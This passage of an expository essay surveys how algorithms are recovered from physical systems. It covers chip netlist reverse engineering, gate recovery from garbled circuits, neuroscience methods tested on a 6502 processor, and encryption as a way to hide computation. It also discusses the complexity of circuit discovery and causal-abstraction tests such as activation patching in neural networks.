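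This kind of matching is designed to ignore most of the choices left open when each wire is read as one bit. AND and OR fall into the same class, and Pruss's inverted adder matches the same library entry as an ordinary adder. The program does not test recodings that combine several wires into one bit.

### How much the tool identified

Subramanyan and colleagues tested their tool on eight netlists that they synthesized from existing designs. They measured coverage, the percentage of a design's gates that belong to a module the tool identified. These are four of the eight.

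| Design | Gates | Coverage | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voting-machine controller | 1,291 | 51% | 10 s |
| 8080 processor | 2,258 | 59% | 60 s |
| 16-bit MIPS processor | 6,986 | 93% | 31 s |
| 32-bit floating-point processor | 14,291 | 85% | 529 s |

Across all eight designs, the tool covered 78% of 39,136 gates in under sixteen minutes, without human help. In a longer paper, *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2014) reported a wider range of coverage, from 45% to 93%. They also analyzed a highly optimized system-on-chip with over 375,000 combinational elements (logic without memory) and covered 68% of its gates.

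Identifying a high percentage of a chip's gates can give a false impression of how much an engineer has understood. Azriel and colleagues point out that repetitive components such as adders and memories are the easiest parts to find and, in many chips, make up most of the gates. The control logic, which determines what happens when, has few gates but probably contains more of the information an engineer wants. They add that nobody has a good way to measure that information, or an agreed definition of "full understanding" of a chip.

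### The chip behind the iPhone's home button

The iPhone 7 contains a small FPGA, named Maggie in Apple's firmware. Klix and colleagues recovered its algorithm without access to the design. They already knew from leaked circuit-board plans and Apple's patents that the chip controls the Taptic Engine, which vibrates to imitate the click of a button, but they didn't know what calculations the chip used.

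One team took an FPGA's configuration file from Apple's publicly available firmware and converted it into a netlist of 5,046 gates. Adders were relatively easy to find because this type of FPGA has special gates for carries, which form visible chains. The team used a solver to confirm what each chain computed. They grouped other gates into registers (which each store a word) and multiplexers by looking for shared control wires and neighbors. The netlist had 5,496 gates after cleanup, and the team assigned 4,570 of them (83%) to some structure, partly by hand.

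Next they needed the order of the bits in each word. An adder's bit order is known because carries travel from low bits to high ones. If its outputs go into a register, the register's bits must have the same order, which can then be used to order the next component's bits. They ordered 605 of the 843 groups of pins outside the control logic this way.

The control logic was too interconnected to separate into individual controllers. Earlier methods assume that each controller appears in the netlist as its own tightly connected cluster, but most of this chip's netlist formed a single cluster. The team therefore built an adapter board that sat between the chip and the phone and recorded the signals going in and out. They replayed these signals in a simulation of the netlist and tracked where data moved, so they only had to analyze the states the chip reaches.

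Almost all the arithmetic happened in four units that multiply numbers and add up the results. The team traced the inputs of each operation to their sources and wrote down an equation for it. They turned the equations into a Python program, whose results matched the recorded outputs. A signal-processing expert then recognized the program's parts, including standard filters and a feedback controller that keeps the vibration close to the intended movement.

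The work took months, much of it spent writing new software. The team had no original design to check against, and matching outputs alone would establish only which function the chip computes, so they repeated the process on an open-source signal-processing design. Their improved tools assigned over 95% of its gates and put every group of bits they ordered in the right order. An expert who hadn't been told what the design was drew a block diagram from the recovered program, and it largely matched the official documentation. This took a few days. The match is good evidence that the method recovers intermediate steps as designers understand them, at least for signal processing. Processors were harder because they use the same bits for many different operations.

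### Permuted address lines

Sometimes an engineer can plan for the loss of bit order. A memory with *n* address lines has 2^*n* locations, one for each pattern of 0s and 1s on the lines. Tools that lay out FPGAs may permute these lines to improve the wiring, which causes trouble if someone later wants to change the memory's contents. Broder, Mitzenmacher and Moll solved this problem in *Unscrambling Address Lines* (1999). Their method stores marker bits at agreed locations before the permutation and uses them afterwards to work out where each line went.

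Suppose there are four lines, numbered 0 to 3, and the layout tool has swapped lines 1 and 2. At the four addresses with only one line set to 1, the marker is 0 if that line's number is even and 1 if it is odd. The other four markers, at addresses with three lines set to 1, distinguish line 0 from line 2 and line 1 from line 3. The reader can't see the second column of this table.

| Lines the reader sets to 1 | Lines set to 1 at the memory | Marker | What the reader learns |
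| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 leads to an even line |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 leads to an even line |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 leads to an odd line |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 leads to an odd line |
| 2, 3 and 0 | 1, 3 and 0 | 0 | 0 leads to 0 |
| 2, 3 and 1 | 1, 3 and 2 | 1 | 1 leads to 2 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 0, 2 and 1 | 0 | 2 leads to 1 |
| 0, 1 and 3 | 0, 2 and 3 | 1 | 3 leads to 3 |

When *n* is a power of two, the method needs *n* log₂ *n* markers. That is 8 of the 16 locations here, but only 64 of 65,536 with sixteen lines.

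The answer is unique because the writer chose the markers to make it unique. Ordinary contents might not reveal the permutation. Of the sixteen possible contents of a memory with two address lines, half have the same bit at 01 and 10. For these, exchanging the lines doesn't change what the memory returns, so the reader can't tell whether anyone exchanged them.

### Recovering hidden gates from the wiring

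*Function Recovery Attacks in Gate-Hiding Garbled Circuits using SAT Solving* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers circuits used in a cryptographic protocol that lets someone run another person's circuit on a private input. The user can see how the gates connect, but not which of the sixteen possible two-input functions each gate computes.

The attack uses a SAT solver to find two assignments of gate types that match every output observed so far but give different outputs for some new input. The attacker runs the circuit on that input, and the result rules out at least one of the two assignments. The attacker repeats this until no such pair exists, at which point all the remaining assignments compute the same function.

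One benchmark circuit with 24 inputs and 112 gates took about four minutes and 48 queries to solve, although it has nearly 17 million possible input combinations. The median for the solved circuits was 20 queries. The hardest functions output 1 for a single input combination and 0 for all others. With eight inputs, these took between 29 and 252 of the 256 possible queries. Runs on some larger circuits exceeded the 24-hour limit or ran out of memory.

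The recovered gate types are consistent with the function but aren't unique, and Yin and colleagues count any equivalent assignment as a success. We can invert the output of an inner gate and change the gates that receive it to compensate, so there are at least as many equivalent assignments as ways to choose which inner gates to invert. The attack can therefore consider only eight of the sixteen types for many gates, which reduces the search.

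Some of the remaining ambiguity goes beyond inversion. For example, a circuit that computes *a* AND *b* might have two gates, where the first receives *a* and *b*, and the second receives the first gate's output and *b*. If the second gate is an AND, the first could be any of the following.

| First gate | Its output for *ab* = 00, 01, 10, 11 |
| --- | --- |
| *a* AND *b* | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| *a* | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
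| *a* XNOR *b* | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| *a* OR NOT *b* | 1, 0, 1, 1 |

These outputs differ only when *b* is 0, and then the second gate outputs 0 whatever it receives. If we also allow other choices for the second gate, twelve of the 256 possible assignments work. An engineer can't tell which of the twelve the chip uses by querying it, however many times, but can by looking at the actual gates.

Engineers who can see the gates face a different problem, because a copy of the netlist is already a perfectly accurate description. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which language models rewrite a netlist, one piece at a time, as the kind of code that designers write. It succeeded for 17 of 21 combinations of model and design, compared with 6 of 21 when a model received the whole netlist at once. To count as a success, the new code must be proved equivalent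 to the netlist, and it must also be compact, since a gate-by-gate copy would pass the equivalence proof. The compactness requirement is a practical version of Millhouse's preference for simple readings.

### A neuroscientist's view of a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from brain research to a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Visual6502 project had reconstructed the chip's 3,510 transistors and their connections from photographs, accurately enough to run video games in simulation. Jonas and Kording used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's three "behaviors".

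Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still reached its first picture.

| Effect | Transistors |
| --- | --- |
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

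(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

It would be wrong to call any of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because they belong to general-purpose parts such as adders. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) attributes the result to one program happening to use a particular register or decoding operation that another doesn't. The lesions correctly show which transistors a game needs to start, but not what those transistors compute.

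The second method was the *tuning curve*, which shows how a neuron's activity varies with some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the most recent pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to a certain brightness, as cells in the visual system are. None of the five they show has a direct role in setting the brightness. The apparent tuning probably comes from differences between stages of the game.

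They had more success with the wiring. A method from their earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), groups elements by their position and connections. In the region that holds three of the processor's registers, it separated the clocked transistors that store bits from those that mostly act as inverters. Another group controlled the transfer of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. An engineer would recognize these groups, but they fall far short of explaining how the processor carries out an instruction.

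Other methods also found some real structure but made mistakes. One tested whether past activity in one region helped predict later activity in another. It correctly showed the registers influencing the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The researchers could identify these only by comparing them with 25 known signals, which a neuroscientist studying an unknown brain wouldn't have.

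Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and a record of every transistor's state, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure. They partly blame the experiments, because starting a game uses many functions at once and no test isolated a single operation. They also say better theories would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them. The hardware tools search for known parts in this way. The tool that covered 59% of the gates in an 8080, another early eight-bit processor, used a library of parts and didn't need to run a program. It started from gates rather than transistors, but grouping transistors into gates is routine.

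Not everyone accepted the comparison with brains. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls it "provocative, but misleading", while Anthony Zador largely agrees with the paper's doubts about current methods. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, supports testing the tools on a fully observable system, but proposes artificial networks because they are somewhat more like brains. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) tries to define success in advance, as a faithful and economical summary of the computation.

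Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, attribute part of the problem to damaging one element at a time. They used a small network that played Space Invaders, scoring 337 on average against 148 for random moves. Removing one particular neuron with all its connections did little harm, yet cutting only its connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection. They then removed many different combinations of elements and calculated each element's *Shapley value*, a game theory measure of its average contribution across combinations. The same neuron now ranked as the most important in the network. Combined lesions are better at finding which parts matter, but to learn what those parts compute, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to study the network's mechanisms separately.

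### What makes a chip readable

Hardware tools succeed largely because designers reuse adders, counters and multiplexers, so a library of known components will match much of a new design. The tools do worst on control logic, which designers write afresh for each chip.

They also rely on each wire carrying one bit. A search through sets of six wires can find a carry function because each bit being added has its own wire. If a chip stored eight-bit numbers in a scrambled encoding, a single meaningful bit could depend on all eight wires, and no set of six would be enough to compute it. An engineer would then have to consider 256! recodings of each word instead of about ten million. The address-line puzzle is easier because the lines are only reordered.

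Finally, most digital chips have a clock. Their latches hold each value until the next tick, so an engineer knows which physical states to translate and when one step of the algorithm has ended. The clock let Klix and colleagues trace a number back through the iPhone chip by finding the tick at which each register had last received a new value.

Engineers who share these assumptions will usually agree on what a chip does, partly by convention. The inverted adder still fits the wiring, but they set it aside because their gate libraries treat a high voltage as 1. A designer who wants to keep an algorithm secret can try to break the assumptions. Klix and colleagues recommend disguising the netlist so that nobody can recover its words, and adding components that nobody can simulate.

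## Can an encoding hide the algorithm from any feasible inspection?

A designer who wants to hide a chip's algorithm can disguise the netlist, and can also use cryptography to keep the data encrypted throughout the computation. Someone who records every wire then still can't tell what the values are.

An observer could fail to find such a machine's algorithm for two reasons. Several algorithms might fit the machine equally well (underdetermination), in which case even unlimited time wouldn't be enough to determine which one it runs. Or only one algorithm might fit, but finding it would take longer than the age of the universe.

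### Masking an XOR circuit

Suppose a circuit has three inputs and two XOR gates. One gate combines the first two inputs, and the other combines that result with the third input. Before sending in any data, the owner tosses a coin for each input wire and inverts the bit on each wire whose coin lands heads. The owner keeps the list of tosses, called *masks*, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

Let *a* and *b* be the true inputs to a gate, *r* and *s* their masks, and ⊕ the XOR operation. The gate receives *a* ⊕ *r* and *b* ⊕ *s*, and it outputs

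(*a* ⊕ *r*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *s*) = (*a* ⊕ *b*) ⊕ (*r* ⊕ *s*).

This is the right answer under a new mask, *r* ⊕ *s*. The hardware needs no changes, and the owner can unmask the final output by combining all three masks.

Suppose an observer records 1, 0 and 1 on the input wires, 1 after the first gate and 0 at the output. These are four of the eight possible sets of masks.

| Masks | True inputs | True value after the first gate | True output |
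| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every row is a correct XOR calculation, and so are the four rows left out. More runs with the same masks show which bits changed from one run to the next, but if the inputs can be anything, all eight sets of masks still fit. No amount of computing power would let an observer tell from the circuit which set is right. The owner's list, which isn't part of the circuit, does identify it.

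In all eight readings the circuit computes two XORs, so the masks have hidden only the data, but data can determine the procedure. An XOR gate copies one input if the other is 0 and inverts it if the other is 1. If the owner uses one wire as a setting, masking that wire hides whether the gate is copying or inverting. A computer's program is a setting in the same sense.

AND gates are harder to mask. Suppose the owner inverts *a* and leaves *b* alone.

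| *a* | *b* | Gate receives | Gate outputs | *a* AND *b* | Mask needed on the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mask needed on the output equals *b*, so it changes with the data and no fixed list can supply it. The same thing happens with every choice of masks except leaving both inputs alone. An observer who knows that the algorithm uses only XOR and AND can therefore label the three wires of any AND gate with certainty. (If the algorithm might also use OR, the observer can swap all the labels, as in Pruss's inverted adder.)

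### When only one key makes sense

Claude Shannon worked out how much coded text an eavesdropper needs before only one decoding makes sense. *An Extension of the Shannon Theory Approach to Cryptography* (Hellman, 1977) simplifies the argument.

Suppose there are 2^*H* equally likely keys, and the eavesdropper tries them all. A wrong key typically turns the text into something like a random string, which makes sense only by luck. If the language has *D* bits of redundancy per character, the chance that a random string of *N* characters is meaningful is 2^(−*ND*). The expected number of wrong keys that give a meaningful message is therefore about

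2^(*H* − *ND*).

The expected number of wrong keys that give possible English falls below one when *N* is greater than *H*/*D*, a length that Shannon called the *unicity distance*. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! keys, so *H* is about 88.4 bits. A letter could carry 4.7 bits, but English carries only about 1.5 per letter, so the redundancy *D* is 3.2 bits per letter and the unicity distance is 28 letters. With 20 letters of coded text, about 20 million wrong keys still give possible English. With 40 letters, the expected number is about one trillionth.

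For hardware, the recorded states correspond to the coded text and the encoding to the key. If a machine scrambles its memory with a 128-bit key, and one bit of each eight-bit byte is determined by the other seven before scrambling, the unicity distance is 128 bytes. After 168 bytes, the expected number of wrong keys that fit is again about one in a trillion, and any real program produces far more data than that.

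The longer the key, the longer an observer must record the machine to identify the encoding. Specifying a random recoding of the joint states of 64 wires takes about 10^21 bits. Each step of the machine supplies at most 64 bits of redundancy, so at a billion steps a second the observer would have to record for more than 500 years. Short keys also give short translations, so a long recording can usually identify the encodings that Millhouse's simplicity criterion favors.

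But for some ciphers, no amount of text is enough to identify the key. Hellman imagines a language in which every letter is equally common and always comes three times in a row, as in FFFXXXLLL. Substituting letters turns any sentence into another equally valid one, so every key fits. The masked XOR circuit is similar, because changing the masks turns one correct XOR calculation into another. An AND gate, by contrast, adds redundancy that the masks don't preserve.

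The argument also requires the observer to decide, before looking, which sequences of decoded states count as sensible computations. If any sequence counts, there is no redundancy, and the observer can't rule out any key.

### Computing on encrypted data

*Homomorphic encryption* solves the problem posed by AND gates. Anyone can compute on the encrypted data without decrypting it, and the owner can then decrypt the result to get what the same computation would have produced from the original data. A *fully* homomorphic scheme allows any computation, and the cryptographer Craig Gentry found the first one. In *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, Wegloop and Vach work through a simplified version that is easy to follow but easy to break.

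The key is a prime number *p*. The owner encrypts a bit by adding it to a multiple of *p*, and decrypts it by dividing by *p* and keeping the remainder. The machine computes AND by multiplying two encrypted bits and NOT by subtracting an encrypted bit from 1. Wegloop and Vach choose their numbers so that two keys, 3 and 5, both give sensible results.

| Number in the machine | Decrypted with key 3 | Decrypted with key 5 |
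| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 × 16 = 160 (AND) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − 160 = −159 (NOT) | 0 | 1 |

The same multiplication and subtraction compute NOT (1 AND 1) = 0 when read with key 3 and NOT (0 AND 1) = 1 when read with key 5. In a longer example with nine input bits, the machine ends with −1,223,600,000, which decrypts to 1 with key 3 and to 0 with key 5. Wegloop and Vach prove that such numbers exist for any two prime keys and any pair of inputs of the same length.

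This doesn't contradict Shannon's argument. Hellman's version assumes that the coded text is no longer than the original, but these numbers are much longer than the single bits they encrypt. Each number has room for two bits, and someone who knew both messages put both in. The machine carries out two calculations at once, because multiplication keeps the remainders for both 3 and 5 correct. Both calculations use the same gates, so the two keys give different data but the same algorithm.

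The toy version is insecure because two encryptions of the same bit always differ by a multiple of the key. With key 3, for example, 16 and 10 both encrypt 1 and differ by 6. Secure schemes hide this pattern by adding a small random error to each number. The errors grow as the machine computes, so it has to reduce them from time to time.

Suppose an observer has a probe on every wire of a machine running a secure encryption scheme. They see ordinary arithmetic on long numbers that look random. They can predict each state from the one before and describe the hardware completely. But they can't tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1, or even whether a variable has the same value at two different times, because the same bit looks different each time it is encrypted.

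Encrypting the data doesn't by itself hide the algorithm, because the observer can still see which gates the machine is evaluating. To hide the algorithm, the owner can also encrypt the program and have the machine run an *interpreter*, a program that carries out any program it receives. The observer then learns only that an interpreter is running, whichever program the owner chose.

In Stoica's coin example, the decoding rule performed the computation it was supposed to find in the machine. That objection doesn't apply to homomorphic encryption, because the key doesn't depend on the answer and decrypting a result takes the same small amount of work however long the computation was. In a scheme that encrypts one bit at a time, each variable also has its own physical region, as Chalmers requires. The decrypted reading therefore meets strict conditions for correctness, but the observer still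 has no practical way to find it.

Nobody has proved that any of these schemes is secure. A proof would have to establish P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Many schemes rely on the difficulty of *learning with errors*, the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from equations that are each slightly wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that a full quantum attack on this problem would break fully homomorphic encryption and much else in cryptography.

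### After the key is gone

Suppose a machine is running an encrypted simulation of a brain, and someone destroys the only key while it is still running. Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata (2025), argues in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that the encrypted computation is still there. Taylor credits the thought experiment to Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, where Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker.

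Taylor assumes that a computer program can be conscious, although she is mainly interested in what the program *believes*. In her thought experiment, someone encrypts such a program and keeps the key beside the computer. Anyone who decrypts the output gets the results of a thinking program, so Taylor treats the encryption as one more layer of software and concludes that the beliefs are still there. Next, someone moves the key away a centimeter at a time until it is a light-year from the computer. It would be strange if moving it one more centimeter made the beliefs disappear. Finally, someone destroys the key. If that ended the beliefs, what the program believes would depend on a distant event that has no effect on the computer. Taylor concludes that the program still has beliefs, though nobody could work them out from the computer's physical state in any reasonable time.

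Shannon's argument gives a further reason to accept the last step in the case of algorithms. If only one short key turns the recording into a sensible computation, destroying the owner's copy of the key doesn't change that. An observer with unlimited time could still find the key by trying every possibility. Taylor similarly argues in the comments that almost all short keys would decrypt the computation to noise.

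Taylor then asks where the beliefs come from. She distinguishes physics from reality, because reality might include things that physics leaves out, as it would if our universe were a simulation. This gives her a trilemma.

One possibility is that even a complete description of reality wouldn't allow anyone to work out the beliefs efficiently. Taylor finds this the least intuitive, because the program's experience would seem to require an extra computation that has nowhere to happen. Another is that reality has more computing power than the physics inside it. If we simulated a world, for example, we might be able to break codes that the creatures in it couldn't. A third is that reality contains more *information* than physics does, such as facts about high-level patterns that nobody can efficiently recover from the particles. Taylor thinks one of the last two is probably right, in which case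 physics doesn't describe everything, but she says she doesn't know what to think.

J Bostock, a commenter on the post, prefers the possibility that Taylor likes least. Bostock sees no reason why someone who knows the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. This is also the natural answer for algorithms, because the mapping condition requires only that a suitable encoding exists, however long it takes to find.

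Another commenter compares the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The state of the air and light determines how a rainbow looks to an observer, even if calculating its appearance from the particles is infeasible, and nobody concludes that rainbows go beyond physics. On this view, Taylor has confused what physics *determines* with what an observer can *reconstruct*. Taylor replies that it isn't clear the rainbow is hard to reconstruct, and that the same explanation should cover both cases. Her deeper reason is that when someone has the result of a very hard computation, we normally assume the computation took place somewhere.

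The objection seems right, at least about algorithms. The encrypted machine has already done the computation that matters by running the program. The remaining hard part is finding the key, which the program doesn't need to do to run.

Bostock also asks why an observer who can build a causal model of an ordinary brain couldn't build the same model of an encrypted one, since encryption is only a reversible change of description. The observer can easily build a causal model of the hardware, but doesn't know the right way to group its states. Taylor answers that searching for that grouping would be as hard as breaking the encryption. Without the key, the program's surroundings look as random as the program itself, so the observer can't use the program's inputs and outputs as clues.

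Another reply is that an observer could encrypt a copy of themselves under the same key as the mind, which in many schemes requires only the public key. The copy could then study the mind from inside the encryption. But its findings would stay encrypted too, and Taylor says such an observer is no longer working from physics alone.

Adele Lopez thinks the argument would be clearer if it used a simulated robot that senses and reasons about its simulated surroundings, instead of consciousness. There are many ways to map the computer's states onto the robot's, and Lopez would rule out the contrived ones by their complexity. That helps define the correct mapping but not find it, because its shortest description may be an instruction to try every key until one works, which would take far too long.

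### Is it hard to find the right part of a network?

Ordinary training doesn't encrypt a network's activations, but finding which units produce a behavior could still be too hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find various kinds of subnetworks in plain layered networks. The transformers behind modern language models also contain networks of this kind.

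Their basic problem is to find, for a given network and input, a set of units within a size limit that gives the same output as the full network when all the other units are removed. Checking one candidate set is quick, but a network with *n* units has 2^*n* sets. The problem is *NP-complete*, so a fast method that always worked could be used to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, and to do so quickly. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

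The proof turns a puzzle about acquaintances into a neural network. Suppose we want to find four people at a party who all know each other. The network has an input unit, a unit for each person and a unit for each pair who know each other. A pair's unit turns on only if the units for both people are on, and the output unit turns on only if at least six pair units are on.

Suppose we find a subnetwork of at most twelve units that still turns the output on. Two of those units are the input and output, and at least six are pairs, which leaves at most four for people. Six pairs among four people means that all four know each other. So anyone who could quickly find small subnetworks could quickly solve the party puzzle, which is NP-hard when the size of the group can vary. The network has only four layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

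Adolfi and colleagues classified many problems like this one. In this table, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

| Task | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a small subnetwork that works by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder |
| Find a small set of units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
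| Find a small set of units that carries one input's output over to other inputs when we copy in its activations | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a subnetwork of any size that works, and one unit it can't do without | fast | open |
| Find units that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | fast | open |

Under standard assumptions, the hard optimization problems have no fast approximation of the kinds the paper considers, so looking for a nearly smallest subnetwork doesn't help. Counting the subnetworks that work is also intractable, even for a single input, so a researcher who has found one usually can't check how many others there are. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) had already found a similar barrier in a model of biological circuits.

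The fourth task in the table is easy because it requires much less. You can start with the whole network, which gives the right output, and remove units one at a time until the output changes. The subnetwork just before that change needs the last unit removed, but any number of its other units may be useless.

Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular automated method by Conmy and colleagues, which removes each component in turn if doing so has little effect. The method is fast, so it is unlikely to be solving the hard problems. It suits the easy one, whose solutions can look convincing while containing superfluous units or failing on untested inputs.

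These results are about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no fast method finds the smallest subnetwork in every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy, since training doesn't build networks to encode the puzzles used in the proofs.

Worst-case hardness is also much weaker than what encryption needs. As Hellman noted in 1977, a code has to be hard to break for nearly every key, not just a few. The NP-complete problems in the table can also be translated into the form that SAT solvers accept, and those solvers often succeed on large practical problems, as they did with the hidden gates in garbled circuits.

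Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but they think experiments so far suggest otherwise. They chose worst-case analysis because researchers know too little about that structure to assume anything about it. Redundancy is one kind of structure that could help. If many subnetworks can produce the same behavior, a search is more likely to find one, but each is then a possible alternative explanation of that behavior.

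## How is an algorithm found in a neural network with a distributed encoding?

The hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues concern the search for a small subnetwork that produces a behavior by any method. Another way to search is to guess the algorithm first and then look for its variables among the network's activations. This requires a precise definition of when activations encode a variable, and many researchers use the one from the theory of *causal abstraction*.

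### Interventions at two levels

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a *mechanism* that calculates its value from other variables. The algorithm that compares two pairs of bits is a causal model. *B*1 records whether the bits in the first pair are equal, *B*2 does the same for the second pair, and the output is 1 if *B*1 and *B*2 agree. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its units, and each unit's mechanism is a weighted sum followed by a non-linear function.

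An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we set *B*2 to 1, it stays at 1 whatever *x*3 and *x*4 are, and the output depends only on *B*1.

To show that an algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of a network, we assign each of the algorithm's variables its own set of units, so that no unit belongs to two variables. We also need a rule for translating the activations of each set into the variable's value. Some units may belong to no variable. Geiger and colleagues then require

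*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_*ω*(*i*)).

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on one or more of the sets of units. *ω*(*i*) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, Run gives the final values of all the variables, and *τ* translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Forcing some units into a state, running the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the forced state and running the algorithm from there. This is the mapping condition with interventions added, and the separate sets of units are much like the separate physical regions that Chalmers requires.

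### A network that can be checked by hand

The small network that compares two pairs of bits satisfies this definition. Its first hidden layer has the activations *h*1 to *h*4. The sum *h*1 + *h*2 is the size of the difference between *x*1 and *x*2, and *h*3 + *h*4 is the size of the difference between *x*3 and *x*4. The second hidden layer has four more units:

*k*1 = max(0, *h*1 + *h*2 − *h*3 − *h*4), *k*2 = max(0, *h*3 + *h*4 − *h*1 − *h*2), *k*3 = *h*1 + *h*2, *k*4 = *h*3 + *h*4.

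The output is

*y* = max(0, *k*1 + *k*2 − 0.99*k*3 − 0.99*k*4),

where, as before, zero translates to 1 and a positive number to 0.

For bits, *k*1 + *k*2 would be enough, since it is positive exactly when one pair differs and the other doesn't. The subtraction is there for inputs that can be any number. The pairs 5, 2 and 4, 3 are both unequal, so the answer should be 1, but they differ by 3 and by 1, which makes *k*1 + *k*2 equal to 2. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 brings the total below zero, and the output is correct. (The weights can't be −1, because the output would then never be positive. With −0.99, the network still goes wrong if one difference is more than 199 times the other.)

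To test whether *h*3 and *h*4 carry *B*2, we run the network on one input, called the *base*, and overwrite those two units with the activations they have on another input, the *source*. This is an *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching.

| | Base | Source | Base with *h*3, *h*4 from source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| *h*1 to *h*4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
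| *B*1, *B*2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| *k*1 to *k*4 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| *y* | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Algorithm's answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The swap gives the base run the source's value of *B*2. Both pairs then count as unequal, so the algorithm outputs 1, and the network does too. Neither input produces a 1 on its own, so the swap can't just have copied the source's answer.

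An interchange intervention sets a variable's units only to activations that some input produces. Forcing *h*1 and *h*2 both to 1 would create a state that no input produces, because at most one of them can be positive. Because the units are equal, this state would translate to *B*1 = 1, but the next layer would receive a sum of 2 and behave as if *x*1 and *x*2 differed. The definition lets the translation leave such states out.

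*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Sixteen inputs give 256 choices of base and source, and either *B*1 or *B*2 can be swapped for each choice, which makes 512 swaps. The network matches the algorithm on all 512, so its IIA is 100%.

The baseline for lower scores is 50%, the score of a swap that does nothing, because in half of these swaps the base and source already have the same value of the variable. If we assign *B*1 to the single unit *k*3 instead of to *h*1 and *h*2, the IIA for *B*1 is 62.5%, but the network gives the right answer in only a quarter of the swaps that should change *B*1.

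### Rotating the activations

In a trained network the variables seldom have units to themselves. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes AND. Its two hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20°:

*h*1 = 0.94*x*1 − 0.34*x*2, *h*2 = 0.34*x*1 + 0.94*x*2.

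The network outputs 1 if *h*1 + *h*2 is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The algorithm copies *x*1 into a variable *V*1 and *x*2 into a variable *V*2, then outputs *V*1 AND *V*2.

Suppose we assign *V*1 to *h*1, and take 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source. Swapping *V*1 should turn the base into 1, 1 and give the answer 1. Instead, *h*1 becomes 0.60 and *h*2 stays at 0.94. The total, 1.54, is too low, so the network outputs 0. The swap fails because each unit holds a mixture of both inputs, so overwriting one unit replaces part of each.

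The mixture can be undone. Define two new coordinates,

*y*1 = 0.94*h*1 + 0.34*h*2, *y*2 = −0.34*h*1 + 0.94*h*2.

Apart from rounding, *y*1 equals *x*1 and *y*2 equals *x*2. If we copy *y*1 from the source and then convert back to *h*1 and *h*2, we get 0.60 and 1.28. The total is 1.88, and the answer is 1, as it should be.

This network allows 32 possible swaps of one variable. All 32 succeed with the new coordinates, and 30 succeed with the original units, so the original units have an IIA of 94% even though they are the wrong coordinates. A swap that did nothing would score 75%, since AND usually outputs 0.

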